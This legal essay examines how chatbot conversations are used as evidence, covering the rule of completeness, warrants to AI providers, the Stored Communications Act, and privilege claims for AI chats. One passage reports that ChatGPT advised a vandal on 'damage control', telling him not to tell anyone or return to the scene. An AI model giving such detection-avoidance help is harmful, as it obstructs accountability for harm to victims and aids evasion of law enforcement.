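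According to the abstract in HKU Law's *Shilun Zhou on Whether chatbot-generated opinion can be trusted* (2026), chatbot opinions are usually excluded because nobody can cross-examine a chatbot. Zhou, a doctoral candidate at the University of Hong Kong, also rejects relying on them, but for a different reason. He or she argues that a judge is not justified in believing a chatbot's statements as testimony because a chatbot cannot have a moral motivation. The article draws on virtue jurisprudence, which ties sound judgment to good character, and recommends this approach for reforming China's evidence law.

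This argument has an advantage over the usual one because a judge can ask a chatbot follow-up questions and get fluent answers, which somewhat resembles cross-examination. Zhou can say that these answers still come from something with no commitment to telling the truth. But courts also rely on thermometers, which have no such commitment either, once someone has shown that they work. Zhou's reasoning is therefore better as an objection to treating a chatbot like a sworn witness than as a reason to reject even output that an expert has validated well.

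Zhou also discusses a chatbot that answers a judge's questions, whereas the poisoner's chatbot answered him at home before anyone had died. A court can use that reply as evidence of what he knew without trusting the chatbot, but it has to trust that the record accurately shows the words he received.

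## When part of a conversation is shown, must the rest be shown

Even an accurate record of a conversation can mislead a jury that sees only part of it. Lawyers in American trials choose their own extracts, so a prosecutor may read out a defendant's most damaging message without the reply that came before it. The rule of completeness lets the other side insist that the missing part be shown too. Courts developed the rule for things that people say and write, so it is a little awkward to apply to chatbot conversations.

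### What Rule 106 allows

When one party shows the jury all or part of a statement, Federal Rule 106 lets the opposing party insist that jurors also see the rest, or "any other statement", right away if fairness requires it. Under the current text, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Rule 106*, the opposing party may do so "over a hearsay objection".

Temple Law School's *Rule 106* uses an invented confession to illustrate the rule's purpose. A suspect tells police that he stabbed a woman, then explains that she had swung a lead pipe at his head and run onto the knife he was holding. If a prosecutor reads out only the first answer, jurors hear him admit to a killing but not that he may have been defending himself. The rule lets the defense require that the rest be introduced immediately. Under the older common law, the defense usually had to wait for cross-examination or its own turn to present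 evidence, by which time jurors might have made up their minds.

The words about hearsay were added to Rule 106 on December 1, 2023. A defendant's own statement is normally hearsay when the defense offers it as true, and federal appeals courts had disagreed about whether Rule 106 allowed it anyway, a dispute Judge Wollenberg traced in *Charlie Willie Steven v. State of Alaska* (2023). The Sixth Circuit thought the rule governed only the timing of evidence. In a 2013 case it agreed that prosecutors had chosen extracts unfairly, but said its precedent "leaves defendants without redress". The D.C. Circuit had held in 1986 that the rule could be fair only if it sometimes admitted evidence that other rules would exclude. The amendment adopted the D.C. Circuit's view on hearsay and extended the rule to unrecorded speech. Judges can still exclude the missing part for other reasons, such as unfair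 prejudice.

The amendment matters less for a chatbot's replies than for the user's own messages. The federal committee's note, quoted in New York State Courts' *Completing and Explaining Writing, Recording, Conversation or Transaction*, explains that some missing statements show only what a person heard before acting. Those were never hearsay. Others help only if they are true, as when a man admits that he owned a murder weapon but adds that he had sold it months earlier. A chatbot's reply usually resembles the first kind, since it shows what the user read before typing again. An omitted message in which the user explained himself resembles the second kind, so it needs the amendment to be admitted.

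### When an extract is misleading

Courts usually ask whether the extract creates a false impression and whether the missing material would correct it. In *United States v. Vallejos* (2014), the Ninth Circuit rejected the defendant's argument for adding the parts of his police interview that prosecutors had cut. Vallejos wanted the full version to convey the "flavor of the interview," show that he had spoken voluntarily, and "humanize" him. He did not show that the edited version gave jurors a false impression.

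Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley applied the same test in *United States v. Depape* (2023). David DePape had attacked Nancy Pelosi's husband with a hammer, and prosecutors planned to use five excerpts from his police interview. Corley refused to let the defense introduce the entire interview, because his lawyers had not identified a misleading impression or explained how the whole recording would correct one. She ruled the same way on his call to a television station. But she told the two sides to discuss any specific passages the defense thought necessary, and scheduled another hearing in case they disagreed. She issued the order a month before the amendment took effect, but would probably have ruled the same way afterward, since the defense's main difficulty was showing that the excerpts misled anyone.

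A lawyer who demands "the whole chat" will therefore probably lose. A better request identifies a message, the false impression it gives and the reply that corrects it. Months of recipes and homework questions might make a defendant more sympathetic, but Vallejos made that argument and lost. The test is also a poor fit for the point Jonathan Rinderknecht's lawyer made, that there were no searches on starting fires. Proving that requires a witness who has reviewed every interaction.

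Bouck (2025), in *Two Rules of Completeness*, argues that courts should let in more of the rest of a conversation. Some nineteenth-century judges let a party bring in anything from the same conversation that related to the subject of the lawsuit, and Bouck thinks the word "fairness" in Rule 106 leaves room for that approach. It would suit chatbot conversations, where a user may explain his purpose long before the message that interests police. But defendants may not want everything shown. In *United States v. Williston*, a murder case Bouck describes, prosecutors played clips in which the suspect seemed remorseless, and the defense wanted to add clips of him crying. The trial judge excluded those clips but offered to play the entire video, and the defense declined because other parts would have hurt his case. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for a year could easily face the same choice.

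### The other speaker's half of the conversation

*Vallejos* and *DePape* were about the defendants' own words. *Steven v. State of Alaska* is closer to a chatbot case because it involved a conversation in which the defendant's answers depended on what the other person said.

A jury convicted Charlie Steven of having sex with a woman he knew was incapacitated by alcohol. In a phone call that police recorded, she told him, "You know I wouldn't approve of it if I was sober", and he answered, "Yea, I know you wouldn't". Prosecutors used that acknowledgment but removed his claim that he had asked her five times and she "kept saying ya". The trial judge allowed most of the cuts. In November 2023 the Alaska Court of Appeals reversed the conviction because the edited call made Steven's words look more like a confession than they were. The court did not find that his claim was true.

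Wollenberg's opinion quotes both speakers' lines from the call, and "Yea, I know you wouldn't" is unclear without the sentence it answers. This supports showing a chatbot's reply alongside a user's "yes", but as an example of practice rather than a holding. Steven needed his own lines, so the court didn't have to decide whether a defendant can insist on the other speaker's words alone.

The woman also testified at Steven's trial, so his lawyer could question her about the call. A chatbot can't be questioned in court about what it wrote. Without the written reply, a defendant who wants jurors to know what the chatbot told him may have to testify himself and give up his right to silence. The reply therefore matters more than the other half of a phone call usually would.

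### States with different rules

Most criminal trials take place in state courts, where the federal amendment doesn't apply. Alabama has adopted a similar change, and the Alaska court reached much the same result by interpreting its existing rule. Other states are narrower:

- Minnesota's highest court held in 2020 that its rule controls only timing, so the missing part must be admissible for some other reason.
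- Kentucky's highest court said in 2000 that prosecutors who use part of a confession do not thereby let the defendant use the rest to assert a defense without facing cross-examination.
- Maine does not extend its rule to separate statements that a person made at other times.

New York's rule comes from court decisions. An 1862 case lets a party add "whatever was said by the same person in the same conversation" if it explains the part already shown. Read literally, this excludes a chatbot's reply, because the user did not write it. But the state courts' current guide refers to "any other part" of a writing or conversation, and a chat transcript is both. New York judges would probably admit the reply despite the older wording when the user's message makes no sense alone.

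Georgia's rule is broader than the federal rule in one respect, because when one side uses an admission, the other has a right to "all the conversation connected therewith". Military courts also give the accused a right to the rest of a confession.

### Applying the rule to a chat

A model's reply is not normally part of the user's statement. John Henry Wigmore, whose treatise shaped American evidence law, thought the "whole" of a statement was the whole thought the speaker meant to express. A user does not express the thoughts in a model's replies unless he adopts them as his own. A reply fits better as "any other statement" that the jury should consider at the same time.

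Rule 801 defines a statement as something a person makes, but that definition applies only to the hearsay rules. If it also governed Rule 106, an AI model's reply could not be an "other statement", and a defendant could not require its introduction. Until 2023, Rule 106 covered "a writing or recorded statement", and a chat log is plainly a writing. The amendment removed those words to bring in unrecorded speech, so reading the new version to exclude writings by software would narrow a rule that the amendment was meant to broaden.

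If a judge rejected that reasoning, the defense could rely on *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988). A Navy pilot's widower had written a letter blaming her fatal crash on a loss of engine power. Opposing lawyers questioned him about passages that suggested pilot error, and the trial judge would not let him explain his main conclusion. The Supreme Court held that when one party's use of part of a document distorts it, the material needed to prevent the distortion is relevant and therefore admissible. The Court's reasoning applies to a chatbot's reply whether or not the reply is a statement. However, it doesn't guarantee that jurors see the reply at the same time as the user's message.

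The federal rule can reach a different conversation, but only if the two are really connected. Even under Georgia's broad rule, the state's highest court treated two phone calls from prison as separate because they covered different topics and unrelated calls came between them. Common-law courts readily made an exception when one statement referred to another. If a user types "use the amounts we settled on yesterday", jurors need yesterday's session to know what he meant. Using the same account and chatbot is not enough by itself to make another session necessary.

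When a user edits a message or asks for a new reply, the earlier version may be saved as a separate branch of the conversation. Suppose a man asks how to open a locked door, the chatbot declines because he may not own it, and he edits the message to add "it's my own house". If his lawyer shows only the edited version, he seems to have mentioned ownership on his own. Prosecutors could fairly insist on showing the abandoned reply too, because either side can invoke Rule 106. A branch he deleted can matter just as much, but only if he read its reply before he typed the message the jury sees, because a branch he opened later cannot explain what he meant earlier.

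A system prompt that the user never saw can't have affected what he knew or what he meant by "yes", so a judge should normally leave it out when the dispute is about his state of mind. It becomes necessary if prosecutors use a reply to suggest that the user talked the chatbot into playing a violent character, when the company that built the app had given it that character.

Rule 106 governs what a jury sees. It does not require a prosecutor or provider to hand anything over, so in each case the party asking for the missing material must already have it.

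### Three versions of an invented conversation

Suppose prosecutors charge a café owner with burning down his kitchen for the insurance money. A month before the fire, he asked a chatbot, "How long can oil sit on a lit burner before it catches fire?" It replied, "It can sometimes take only minutes. Has someone on your staff been walking away from the stove?" He typed, "Yes, exactly." The chatbot recommended an automatic shutoff and added, "Your insurer could reject a claim if you knew about this and did nothing." He then asked, "Would they pay if nobody knew?" The chatbot answered, "Hiding it could be fraud. Tell your insurer and fix the problem."

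| What prosecutors show | Impression it gives | What the judge should add on request |
|---|---|---|
| Only the owner's three messages | He was planning a fire and a false claim | The reply about staff and the reply about the insurer |
| The oil question and the last question, each with its answer | He brought up insurance himself, right after asking about fire | "Yes, exactly" and the reply about the insurer |
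| All six lines | He had a careless cook and was tempted to hide it | Nothing |

The version with only his messages is the most misleading, because "Yes, exactly" seems to confirm something sinister and nothing shows that "they" are insurers or what it is that nobody would know. Including two of the chatbot's replies corrects this. Its last reply isn't needed, because it came after everything he typed and can't change what he meant. Prosecutors may still want that reply to prove that he was warned about fraud, and they can offer it without relying on Rule 106.

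The version with selected pairs is more deceptive because it looks fair when each question appears with its answer, and jurors have no obvious reason to suspect a gap. They would not learn that the chatbot raised insurance first, or that the owner had confirmed he was worried about an employee.

"Yes, exactly" is also the one addition that could cause a serious hearsay dispute, because the defense wants jurors to believe that a cook had been leaving the stove. A federal judge can admit it under the amended rule. A Minnesota judge might exclude it and admit only the chatbot's replies, so jurors would see the question about staff but no answer.

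The whole conversation does not prove the owner is innocent. He may have lied to the chatbot about the cook, and his last question suggests he was willing to mislead his insurer. Prosecutors can argue both points to the jury. The judge has to decide only whether the extract misrepresents the conversation, not whether the owner was telling the truth in it. If his lawyer also asked for forty messages about menus from the day before, the judge should refuse.

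### What the police report left out about Ryan Schaefer

The case of Ryan Schaefer, the student who damaged 17 cars at Missouri State University in August 2025, shows the difference between a summary and a transcript. His conversation with ChatGPT began about ten minutes after the vandalism ended. The Independent's *Vandal charged after confessing crime to ChatGPT* quotes several of his messages from the 2025 court papers, including "qill I go to jail" and an admission that he had been smashing the windshields of random cars. The police report described ChatGPT's replies, without quoting them, as "tips about the potential outcome of getting caught" or of taking part in such behavior, according to Mark (2026), in *Chat GPT gives tips on how to get away with college vandalism*.

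Local coverage of the charging papers was more favorable to ChatGPT. Above the Law's *Arrested Man Learns ChatGPT Isn’t His Lawyer So Much As It’s Evidence* (2025) quotes a report that ChatGPT had urged the user to "seek help". A reader who saw only that phrase would have thought the chatbot had responded responsibly.

A 30-page log that became public in September 2026 shows that it also helped him avoid getting caught. Tech Times UK's *'Don't Admit Anything'* (2026) reports that ChatGPT first told Schaefer that what he had done was "serious". It then wrote that "what matters now is damage control" and advised him not to tell anyone or return to the scene. If police knocked, it said, "You do not have to explain yourself". When he mentioned that he was back at his apartment eating mozzarella sticks, it told him that "the less noise you make, the better your odds of staying out of trouble".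 (Tech Times UK also says that police obtained the log through a public records request. They had already found the conversation on his phone, so it is much more likely that a journalist made the request.)

The advice about talking to police fairly states his rights, and many lawyers would have given it. The advice to keep quiet and stay away from the scene is practical help with avoiding detection. "Tips about the potential outcome of getting caught" hardly describes either. The phrase "seek help" may still be accurate, because the conversation lasted about an hour and the police statement also mentioned violent remarks that could have prompted that response.

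The omission was serious for judging ChatGPT but mattered much less for judging Schaefer. The replies came after the damage, so they could not have encouraged it, and his admission about the windshields makes sense without them. The police also had other evidence. 97X, a radio station, reported that his shoes matched prints on several cars, that phone records placed him at the parking lot, and that he had admitted to a witness he smashed a windshield. Slashdot's *Cops* (2025) quotes a report that, when officers confronted him with surveillance footage, he conceded that the suspect resembled him.

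Quoting the replies in 2025 probably would not have changed Schaefer's guilty plea. No published account links them to the plea, and he had read them himself, so he knew what the summary left out. The replies would have been most useful at sentencing. His initial denial to police looks slightly less calculated if software had just told him "don't admit anything if asked", though guilty people often deny things without any advice. A prosecutor could answer that he had spent an hour asking how to escape responsibility. He received probation, so there was limited room for a better result.

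The rule of completeness could not have corrected the police report, because it controls what a jury sees at trial, not how officers summarize a conversation when they seek charges. If the case had gone to trial instead of ending in a guilty plea, Missouri's version of the rule might have been generous to the defendant. In 1926 the state's highest court endorsed a rule that someone whose oral admission the other side has used may show "the entire statement which was made at the same time".

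### Replies that no longer exist

Schaefer's replies were still on his phone, but a judge can't order a party to show a reply that nobody has kept. Temple Law School suggests asking the judge to exclude a misleading extract under Rule 403, but it is hard to show that a message is misleading without the reply. The defendant can testify about what the chatbot wrote, but he would then face cross-examination, and jurors may distrust a memory that helps him. If the café owner's conversation survived only as a list of his own messages, his lawyer could tell the jury that "Yes, exactly" answered a question about a careless cook, but couldn't show them the chatbot's question.

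## Who can obtain the replies before trial

A lawyer who wants to correct a misleading extract must first get the missing reply. Prosecutors have the strongest means, because a judge can authorize them to take a conversation from the company that runs the chatbot. Defendants can usually get their own conversations, but federal law may stop them from getting anyone else's. Families and opponents in civil suits mostly depend on subpoenas. Some users argue that their conversations are privileged, which would limit what any opponent could use.

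### Warrants to providers

To get a search warrant, an officer describes the records sought from a provider and explains in a sworn affidavit why they probably contain evidence of a crime. If a judge approves, the officer sends the warrant to the provider, whose staff find the data and return copies. Investigators then search the copies for what the warrant covers. The main statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which controls when companies may disclose messages they hold for customers. Parts of it would let police obtain older messages with less than a warrant, but a federal appeals court held in 2010 that the Fourth Amendment requires one for email, and large providers have generally insisted on one since.

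OpenAI (2026) takes the same approach to ChatGPT. A subpoena is enough for non-content data, such as the account holder's details, but police need a warrant or its equivalent for content, except in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. Both companies count replies as content. OpenAI defines content as text or files "input or output", and Anthropic includes both users' prompts and the responses they receive.

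OpenAI supplies only the data that the legal document specifies, so the wording of a warrant can determine whether a case file contains any of the model's replies. A detective who asks for "all messages sent by the suspect" might receive only the suspect's side of the conversation. A request for "content" should produce the replies, but perhaps not the model version or the safety flags, which the user neither typed nor received.

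The table combines OpenAI's report for the second half of 2025 with the newer totals on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

| Type of request | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure | Accounts disclosed | Received, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 224 | 146 | 307 | 620 |
| Content | 75 | 62 | 84 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 1 | 28 |

Requests for content nearly doubled in six months. In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to about five of every six such requests, but to only one of the ten emergency requests. It normally tells users before disclosing their data, unless the law forbids it. Providers that resist requests can end up in court. Vercel, a web-hosting company, agreed to pay the government's costs after a dispute over a federal warrant, according to a June filing published by the U.S. Department of Justice (2026).

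Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland contract with OpenAI's Irish company, which requires an order authorized by an Irish judge before it releases their conversations. Police in other countries must request one through government channels, so an American detective may wait much longer for a French user's conversation than for a Floridian's.

### The warrant that quoted ChatGPT's replies

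The first known federal warrant for an OpenAI user's data came from an investigation of dark-web sites that distributed child sexual abuse material. According to Pfefferkorn's *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, the sites' administrator told an undercover Homeland Security agent in chats that he or she used ChatGPT, and shared specific prompts with all or part of the replies. The affidavit included two prompts and their responses. The government sought data on the account behind them, including its other conversations and payment data. OpenAI replied with a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public, and the government has since arrested a suspect.

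The replies made this search much more precise. Many people may type the same question, but random sampling makes a long reply nearly unique. If a second user had a 90 percent chance of getting the same next token at every step, the chance of an identical 200-token reply would be 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion. The method fails for short replies such as "Yes", and it works only if the suspect copied the text accurately.

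Riana Pfefferkorn, who studies surveillance law at Stanford, considers this warrant properly limited because it sought whichever account had entered one specific prompt and received two long, specific responses. She worries more about later warrants. Police have used "reverse" warrants to make Google identify everyone who searched for a particular phrase or was near a particular place, without first suspecting any of them. A warrant for everyone who asked ChatGPT whether sleeping pills can kill would similarly identify nurses, novelists and worried parents. Pfefferkorn asks whether judges will approve such requests, and whether OpenAI would fight one aimed at protesters or people seeking abortions.

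She also asks how OpenAI can search for a prompt or a reply when the warrant names no account, and how far back it can look. Under the company's current policy, police must still identify the account "unambiguously", and a quoted prompt alone can't do that. OpenAI evidently managed to identify an account from a prompt in 2025. If it can find a conversation from a reply's exact wording, a defendant with only a screenshot could ask it to find the original.

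### What prosecutors must share

Once police obtain a chatbot conversation, the defense can usually see it. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must disclose evidence that favors the accused and is material to guilt or punishment. Evidence is material, broadly, if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result. In the invented café case, the chatbot's question about a careless cook favors the owner. But he had already read it, and many courts hold that prosecutors have not suppressed evidence the defendant already knew about.

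Federal Criminal Rule 16 is more useful to a defendant than the duty to disclose favorable evidence because it also covers evidence that doesn't help him. At his request, prosecutors must hand over relevant written statements he made. The chatbot's replies are not his statements, but the rule also covers documents that prosecutors plan to use in their main case, that are material to preparing the defense, or that they took from him. If officers copied the conversation from his phone, he can inspect all of it.

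Both duties apply only to material the government has, not to records that only OpenAI holds. If detectives asked the company only for the owner's messages, prosecutors could comply with *Brady* and Rule 16 without producing any of the model's replies. Many states have broader disclosure rules than the federal one, but these also mostly cover material that officials already have.

### The defendant's own account

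The account's owner can often get the replies by downloading his history, or by asking a relative with his password to do it. If that fails, his lawyer can ask for a subpoena under Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 17, which lets a court order someone outside the case to produce documents before trial. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court required the party seeking documents to show that they are relevant, admissible and specifically identified. A defendant has a good chance of meeting that test if he remembers when a conversation took place and roughly what the chatbot wrote, but not if he asks for a year of chats in the hope of finding something useful.

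The Stored Communications Act should not prevent a defendant from obtaining the replies he received, because it allows a company to disclose a message with the sender's or recipient's consent. The defendant sent the messages and received the replies, so his consent should cover both. But consent only permits disclosure, so a court may still have to compel a provider that refuses.

OpenAI's published procedures don't explain how a criminal defendant can request the replies. Its policy on government requests excludes "civil or criminal litigants", and the instructions that OpenAI (2026) issued in April for everyone else cover only civil proceedings. A valid subpoena binds the company even without published instructions, but a court-appointed lawyer with little time has to work out the procedure alone. A defendant in a state court outside California may also need a California court's help to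 enforce the subpoena.

European users can also use the General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Replies that discuss the user's own situation should normally count as personal data. The right covers only a person's own data, so it would be of little use to a defendant who wants someone else's conversation.

### Other people's conversations

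Suppose the café owner's lawyer learns that the cook had asked ChatGPT how long a burner could stay on unattended. The reply would show whether ChatGPT had warned the cook, and it could support the owner's account of the fire. Police could seek a warrant for it, but they already have a suspect and nobody can make them apply for one. The lawyer can ask for a subpoena, but the Act bars the companies it covers from disclosing the contents of customers' communications except in listed circumstances, which include a warrant but not a defendant's subpoena.

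Whether the Act covers chatbots is unsettled. It applies to companies that let people send and receive messages, and to companies that offer the public computer storage or processing. Courts have held that a business is not in the first group merely because customers write to it through its website. ChatGPT fits the second group better because it processes what users send and stores the results. Congress wrote the Act in 1986, but it protects material "created by means of computer processing" of what a customer sent, which describes a chatbot's reply well.

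For the Act to protect this material, the company must also hold it solely to provide storage or processing and not be authorized to access it for anything else. Anthropic's privacy policy of February 2025, for example, allowed the company to use both inputs and outputs to train Claude. A company that trains new models on its customers' conversations is arguably using them for a purpose of its own, and so may not meet this condition.

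A California court accepted a similar argument about social media. According to Justia's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*, prosecutors in San Diego charged Adrian Pina with murdering his brother Samuel and trying to murder another man. Pina's lawyers subpoenaed two years of Samuel's posts and messages from Snap and Meta, hoping to show that Samuel had a violent character. Snap refused and Meta ignored the subpoena, but the trial judge ordered both to comply. In 2024 the California Court of Appeal held that the companies' ability to use customers' information for their own business "takes them outside the strictures of the Act". The judge would review the material first.

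The California Supreme Court (2026) still listed the case as pending on July 31, almost two years after it granted review. It will consider whether the Act bars the disclosure and whether Pina showed good cause. The same court ruled in *Facebook, Inc. v. Superior Court* (Justia, 2018) that the Act does not protect posts that users had made public. That ruling is of little help with chatbot conversations, which are private unless the user shares them.

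If the appeal court's reading survives, the cook's privacy may depend on a setting, because the Act would probably cover his provider only if it had agreed not to train on his chats. The ruling could also weaken users' protection from the police, because the Act's warrant requirement for stored content depends on the same condition. Users would then have to rely on the Fourth Amendment and the providers' own policies. Yamada, in *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in a California Case With Global Privacy Implications*, raises a related concern on behalf of the Wikimedia Foundation and others, that foreign authorities could demand data without going through proper judicial channels. These are serious drawbacks for a ruling meant to help one defendant. An article in Lawfare argued that the state's highest court should reverse the ruling and Congress should update the Act.

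### Wexler's reading of the Act

Rebecca Wexler, a law professor at Columbia, argues in *Privacy as Privilege*, a 2021 Harvard Law Review article, that the Act doesn't block defense subpoenas, regardless of how a company uses its data. The Act never mentions these subpoenas, and most courts have treated this silence as a ban. Wexler replies that a general duty of confidentiality doesn't normally excuse anyone from producing evidence. Banks and employers, for example, owe people confidentiality but still answer subpoenas. The Supreme Court has told judges not to read a confidentiality statute as blocking evidence unless its words require that, and she thinks the Act's words don't.

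The main objection to Wexler's reading is that Congress forbade disclosure to "any person or entity" and then listed exceptions, one of which refers to detailed rules for government access. If Congress had meant to include defendants, it might have mentioned them too. The District of Columbia's highest court accepted that argument in 2019. Wexler's reading is arguably fairer, because it would let a judge weigh the cook's privacy against the owner's need instead of refusing automatically. But a trial judge who adopted it would depart from most earlier decisions.

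An Oregon case seemed likely to test these questions in 2026. David Ayon-Urbano, whose charges include second-degree murder, says he acted in self-defense and wants Instagram messages that he believes would support him. OPB's *A shooting in Oregon could reshape social media privacy* (2026) reports that his lawyer also hoped to show he was caught between rival gangs. The trial judge blocked the defense's subpoena to Meta. Ayon-Urbano argued that if the Act did prevent him from getting the messages, it violated his constitutional right to compel evidence.

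Wexler and other law professors supported Ayon-Urbano in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Law Professors in Support of Defendant-Relator David Ayon-Urbano* (2026). According to NACDL's *Oregon v Ayon-Urbano*, a coalition of defense organizations argued that courts had misread the Act. Meta's *Answering Brief on the Merits* (2026) responded that Ayon-Urbano himself had not claimed the Act allowed disclosure, and that the court therefore needn't consider that argument.

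In *State of Oregon v. David Ayon-Urbano* (2026), the Oregon Supreme Court declined on June 4 to decide the issue. Ayon-Urbano could raise it on appeal, Meta had promised to keep the records until the case ended, and he was already pursuing the information by other means. The judges also noted that nobody had asked the trial court whether the parties' assumptions about the Act were correct. Wexler's argument therefore remains open for a later case, but no defendant can yet rely on it.

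Defense lawyers who want a witness's chatbot replies do better to start with the witness. The Stored Communications Act restricts companies, not their customers, so a judge can order the witness to produce his own copy. He may object that this would incriminate him, and he may have deleted the copy.

### Families and opponents in civil suits

A dead user's estate may also want the conversations. Stein-Erik Soelberg posted videos of some of his exchanges with ChatGPT before he killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI that December. Its complaint alleges that Soelberg's estate asked OpenAI for his full chats and that OpenAI refused. The videos show replies that Soelberg chose to record, so they are a poor guide to what ChatGPT wrote in the days before the killing.

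The complaint argues that the chats became the property of his estate because users own their content under OpenAI's terms. That content includes the replies as well as the messages. But owning the rights in a text does not necessarily entitle someone to the only copy. The writer of a letter, for example, usually has no right to get it back from the recipient.

The law on a dead person's messages is also more favorable to estates than a strict reading of the Stored Communications Act suggests. In 2017, the highest court in Massachusetts held that the people managing a dead man's estate could consent on his behalf to the disclosure of his Yahoo email. Most states have since adopted laws that often require evidence that the dead user had agreed to release the contents of electronic communications. Those laws are as unclear as the federal Act about whether a conversation with software counts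 as an electronic communication.

A family is in a stronger position if it sues the AI company, because parties to a lawsuit must normally produce relevant records. The company can ask the judge to restrict who sees them, so the family may be able to read the replies and show them to experts but not be free to publish them.

People suing someone other than OpenAI have to subpoena it as a third party. The company accepts civil subpoenas from two courts in California, or from elsewhere once a California court has approved them. If the user is the opposing party, OpenAI may object until the person seeking the chats has tried to get them from the user.

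This kind of subpoena failed for a different reason in a New York business dispute. Alpha Tech Lending had sued its former president, John Recchio III, over a competing venture. Recchio denied the claims, represented himself and apparently used ChatGPT for his court papers. According to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026), the company subpoenaed OpenAI for his prompts, uploads and outputs to test the "basis, accuracy and authenticity" of his case.

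Justice Rhonda Fischer quashed the subpoena on June 4. She ruled that the work-product doctrine, which protects material people prepare for litigation, covered Recchio's exchanges with AI tools. The plaintiffs said they would appeal. Her ruling makes sense for a man acting as his own lawyer, since his opponents would otherwise get drafts and strategy that a represented party could keep private. It would not protect a man who asked ChatGPT about a crime before anyone expected litigation.

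### Bradley Heppner's 31 documents

A criminal case had the opposite result. Bradley Heppner used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defenses after a grand jury subpoena, when it was clear that he was the target of a fraud investigation. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges when they searched his home in November 2025. His lawyers claimed privilege, so prosecutors agreed not to read the documents until a judge had ruled.

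Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, found that the documents failed at least two of these requirements and probably all three. Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the privilege claim. The exchanges were also not confidential, because users accept a privacy policy that lets Anthropic collect inputs and outputs, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities.

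Judge Jed Rakoff found the purpose of the exchanges a closer question. Heppner said he had used Claude so that he could talk to his lawyers, but they had not told him to use it. Rakoff therefore considered whether Heppner had sought legal advice from Claude itself, and said that Claude disclaims giving any. He relied on a reply that prosecutors got by asking Claude whether it gives legal advice. Like the answer Gizmodo got to the dumpster question, this reply was weak evidence of what the chatbot had told someone else. The 31 documents would have been much better evidence of whether Claude advised Heppner, although the result would have been the same because Rakoff had two other grounds.

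Rakoff also rejected the work-product claim, reasoning that the doctrine mainly protects lawyers' thinking and that Heppner had acted on his own. The defense conceded that the documents had affected its lawyers' strategy but did not reflect that strategy when Heppner created them. Rakoff left open the possibility that Claude could have counted as a lawyer's agent if a lawyer had directed Heppner to use it.

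### Roth and Wexler's necessity test

Roth and Wexler argue in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* that Rakoff asked the wrong question. American courts already protect some conversations with people who are not lawyers. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court extended attorney-client privilege to an accountant who helped a law firm understand its client's affairs. The court compared him to an interpreter, and saw no significant difference between an interpreter the lawyer supplies and one the client brings. The test is whether the third person was "necessary, or at least highly useful" for the legal consultation.

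On this view, a client who uses Claude to organize a confusing story before meeting a lawyer might have privilege, while one who only wants a second opinion usually would not. The client would have to prove the need, perhaps with a statement from the lawyer. Roth and Wexler also dispute Rakoff's point about confidentiality. They argue that the law requires reasonable precautions, not a close reading of an online service's terms.

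Roth and Wexler argue persuasively that the absence of a lawyer shouldn't end the inquiry. Their test is harder to meet than it first appears, though, because courts have refused protection where a third person was merely convenient, or even significantly helped the lawyer. An interpreter supplies something the lawyer lacks, while a chatbot more often does work that the lawyer could do with more time. Roth and Wexler answer that a lawyer with unlimited time could also learn accounting, and that public defenders have far too little of it. Their reply is fair, but judges would have to extend *Kovel* further than they have so far to accept it. Roth and Wexler accept that Heppner might have lost under their test too.

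The criticism of the work-product ruling has more support in the text of the federal rules. Criminal Rule 16 exempts from pretrial disclosure documents "made by the defendant" during the investigation or defense. Rakoff noted that the rule governs what a defendant must hand over, whereas agents had seized Heppner's documents with a warrant. The exemption therefore may not have protected those documents, but it does undermine the idea that only lawyers' work deserves protection.

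Prosecutors can often get the conversation before a judge decides any of this. Richard Kim, a former chief executive charged with defrauding investors in his company Zero Edge, tried to stop a warrant to OpenAI on June 15, 2026. His lawyers said that his ChatGPT prompts concerned his communications with them. Judge Lorna Schofield told OpenAI not to respond while she considered the motion, as Lee (2026), in *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege*, reported. (Despite that headline, Kim was still awaiting trial, and the document was a warrant.)

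Schofield denied the motion a week later. Roth and Wexler cite her order as an example of a broader rule that privilege doesn't prevent police from seizing records under a valid warrant. Privilege can still limit what they do with the records afterward. A separate team of government lawyers, or an outsider appointed by the court, can remove privileged material before the trial prosecutors read it. So even when a motion like Kim's fails, prosecutors may not be able to use every conversation they obtain.

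### A new privilege for conversations with AI

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested an "AI privilege" that would go further than existing law. He wrote that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege* reported that OpenAI was then under the preservation order in The New York Times's copyright case. The company had an obvious interest in the idea, though users would benefit too.

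Congress or the courts could create such a privilege. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 501, judges develop privileges case by case, and in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996) the Supreme Court recognized one for psychotherapy. The Court reasoned that patients need confidence in their privacy to speak frankly, and that without the privilege much of the evidence would never exist.

Ira Robbins, a law professor at American University, opposes a privilege for AI conversations in *Against an AI Privilege* (2025). In a passage that Rakoff quoted, Robbins argues that recognized privileges depend on "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes the client duties and can face discipline, whereas a chatbot has no license. Robbins also doubts that courts could sort conversations by purpose afterward, since a user may ask for legal help, a recipe and an alibi in one evening.

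His point about sorting is strong against a blanket privilege but weaker against a narrow one for preparing a legal case, because judges already sort lawyers' emails this way. The reasoning in *Jaffee* also supports him for now. People evidently confide in chatbots without any privilege, so a new one might make them only slightly franker while hiding a great deal of evidence. That could change if users become more guarded after further prosecutions.

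### Whether a privilege would cover the reply

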